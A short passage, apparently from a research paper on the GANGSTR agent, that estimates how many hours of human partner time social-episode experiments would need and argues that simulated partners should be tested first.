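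Experiments with simulated partners could answer most of this question before anyone recruits people. The smallest tested share of social episodes with which GANGSTR discovered every class of test arrangement was 0.2%. At that share, the first 120,000 episodes would include 240 social episodes, or four hours of a person's time at a minute each. Ten runs would take 40 hours, which is practical once the simulated experiments have shown what to measure and when.
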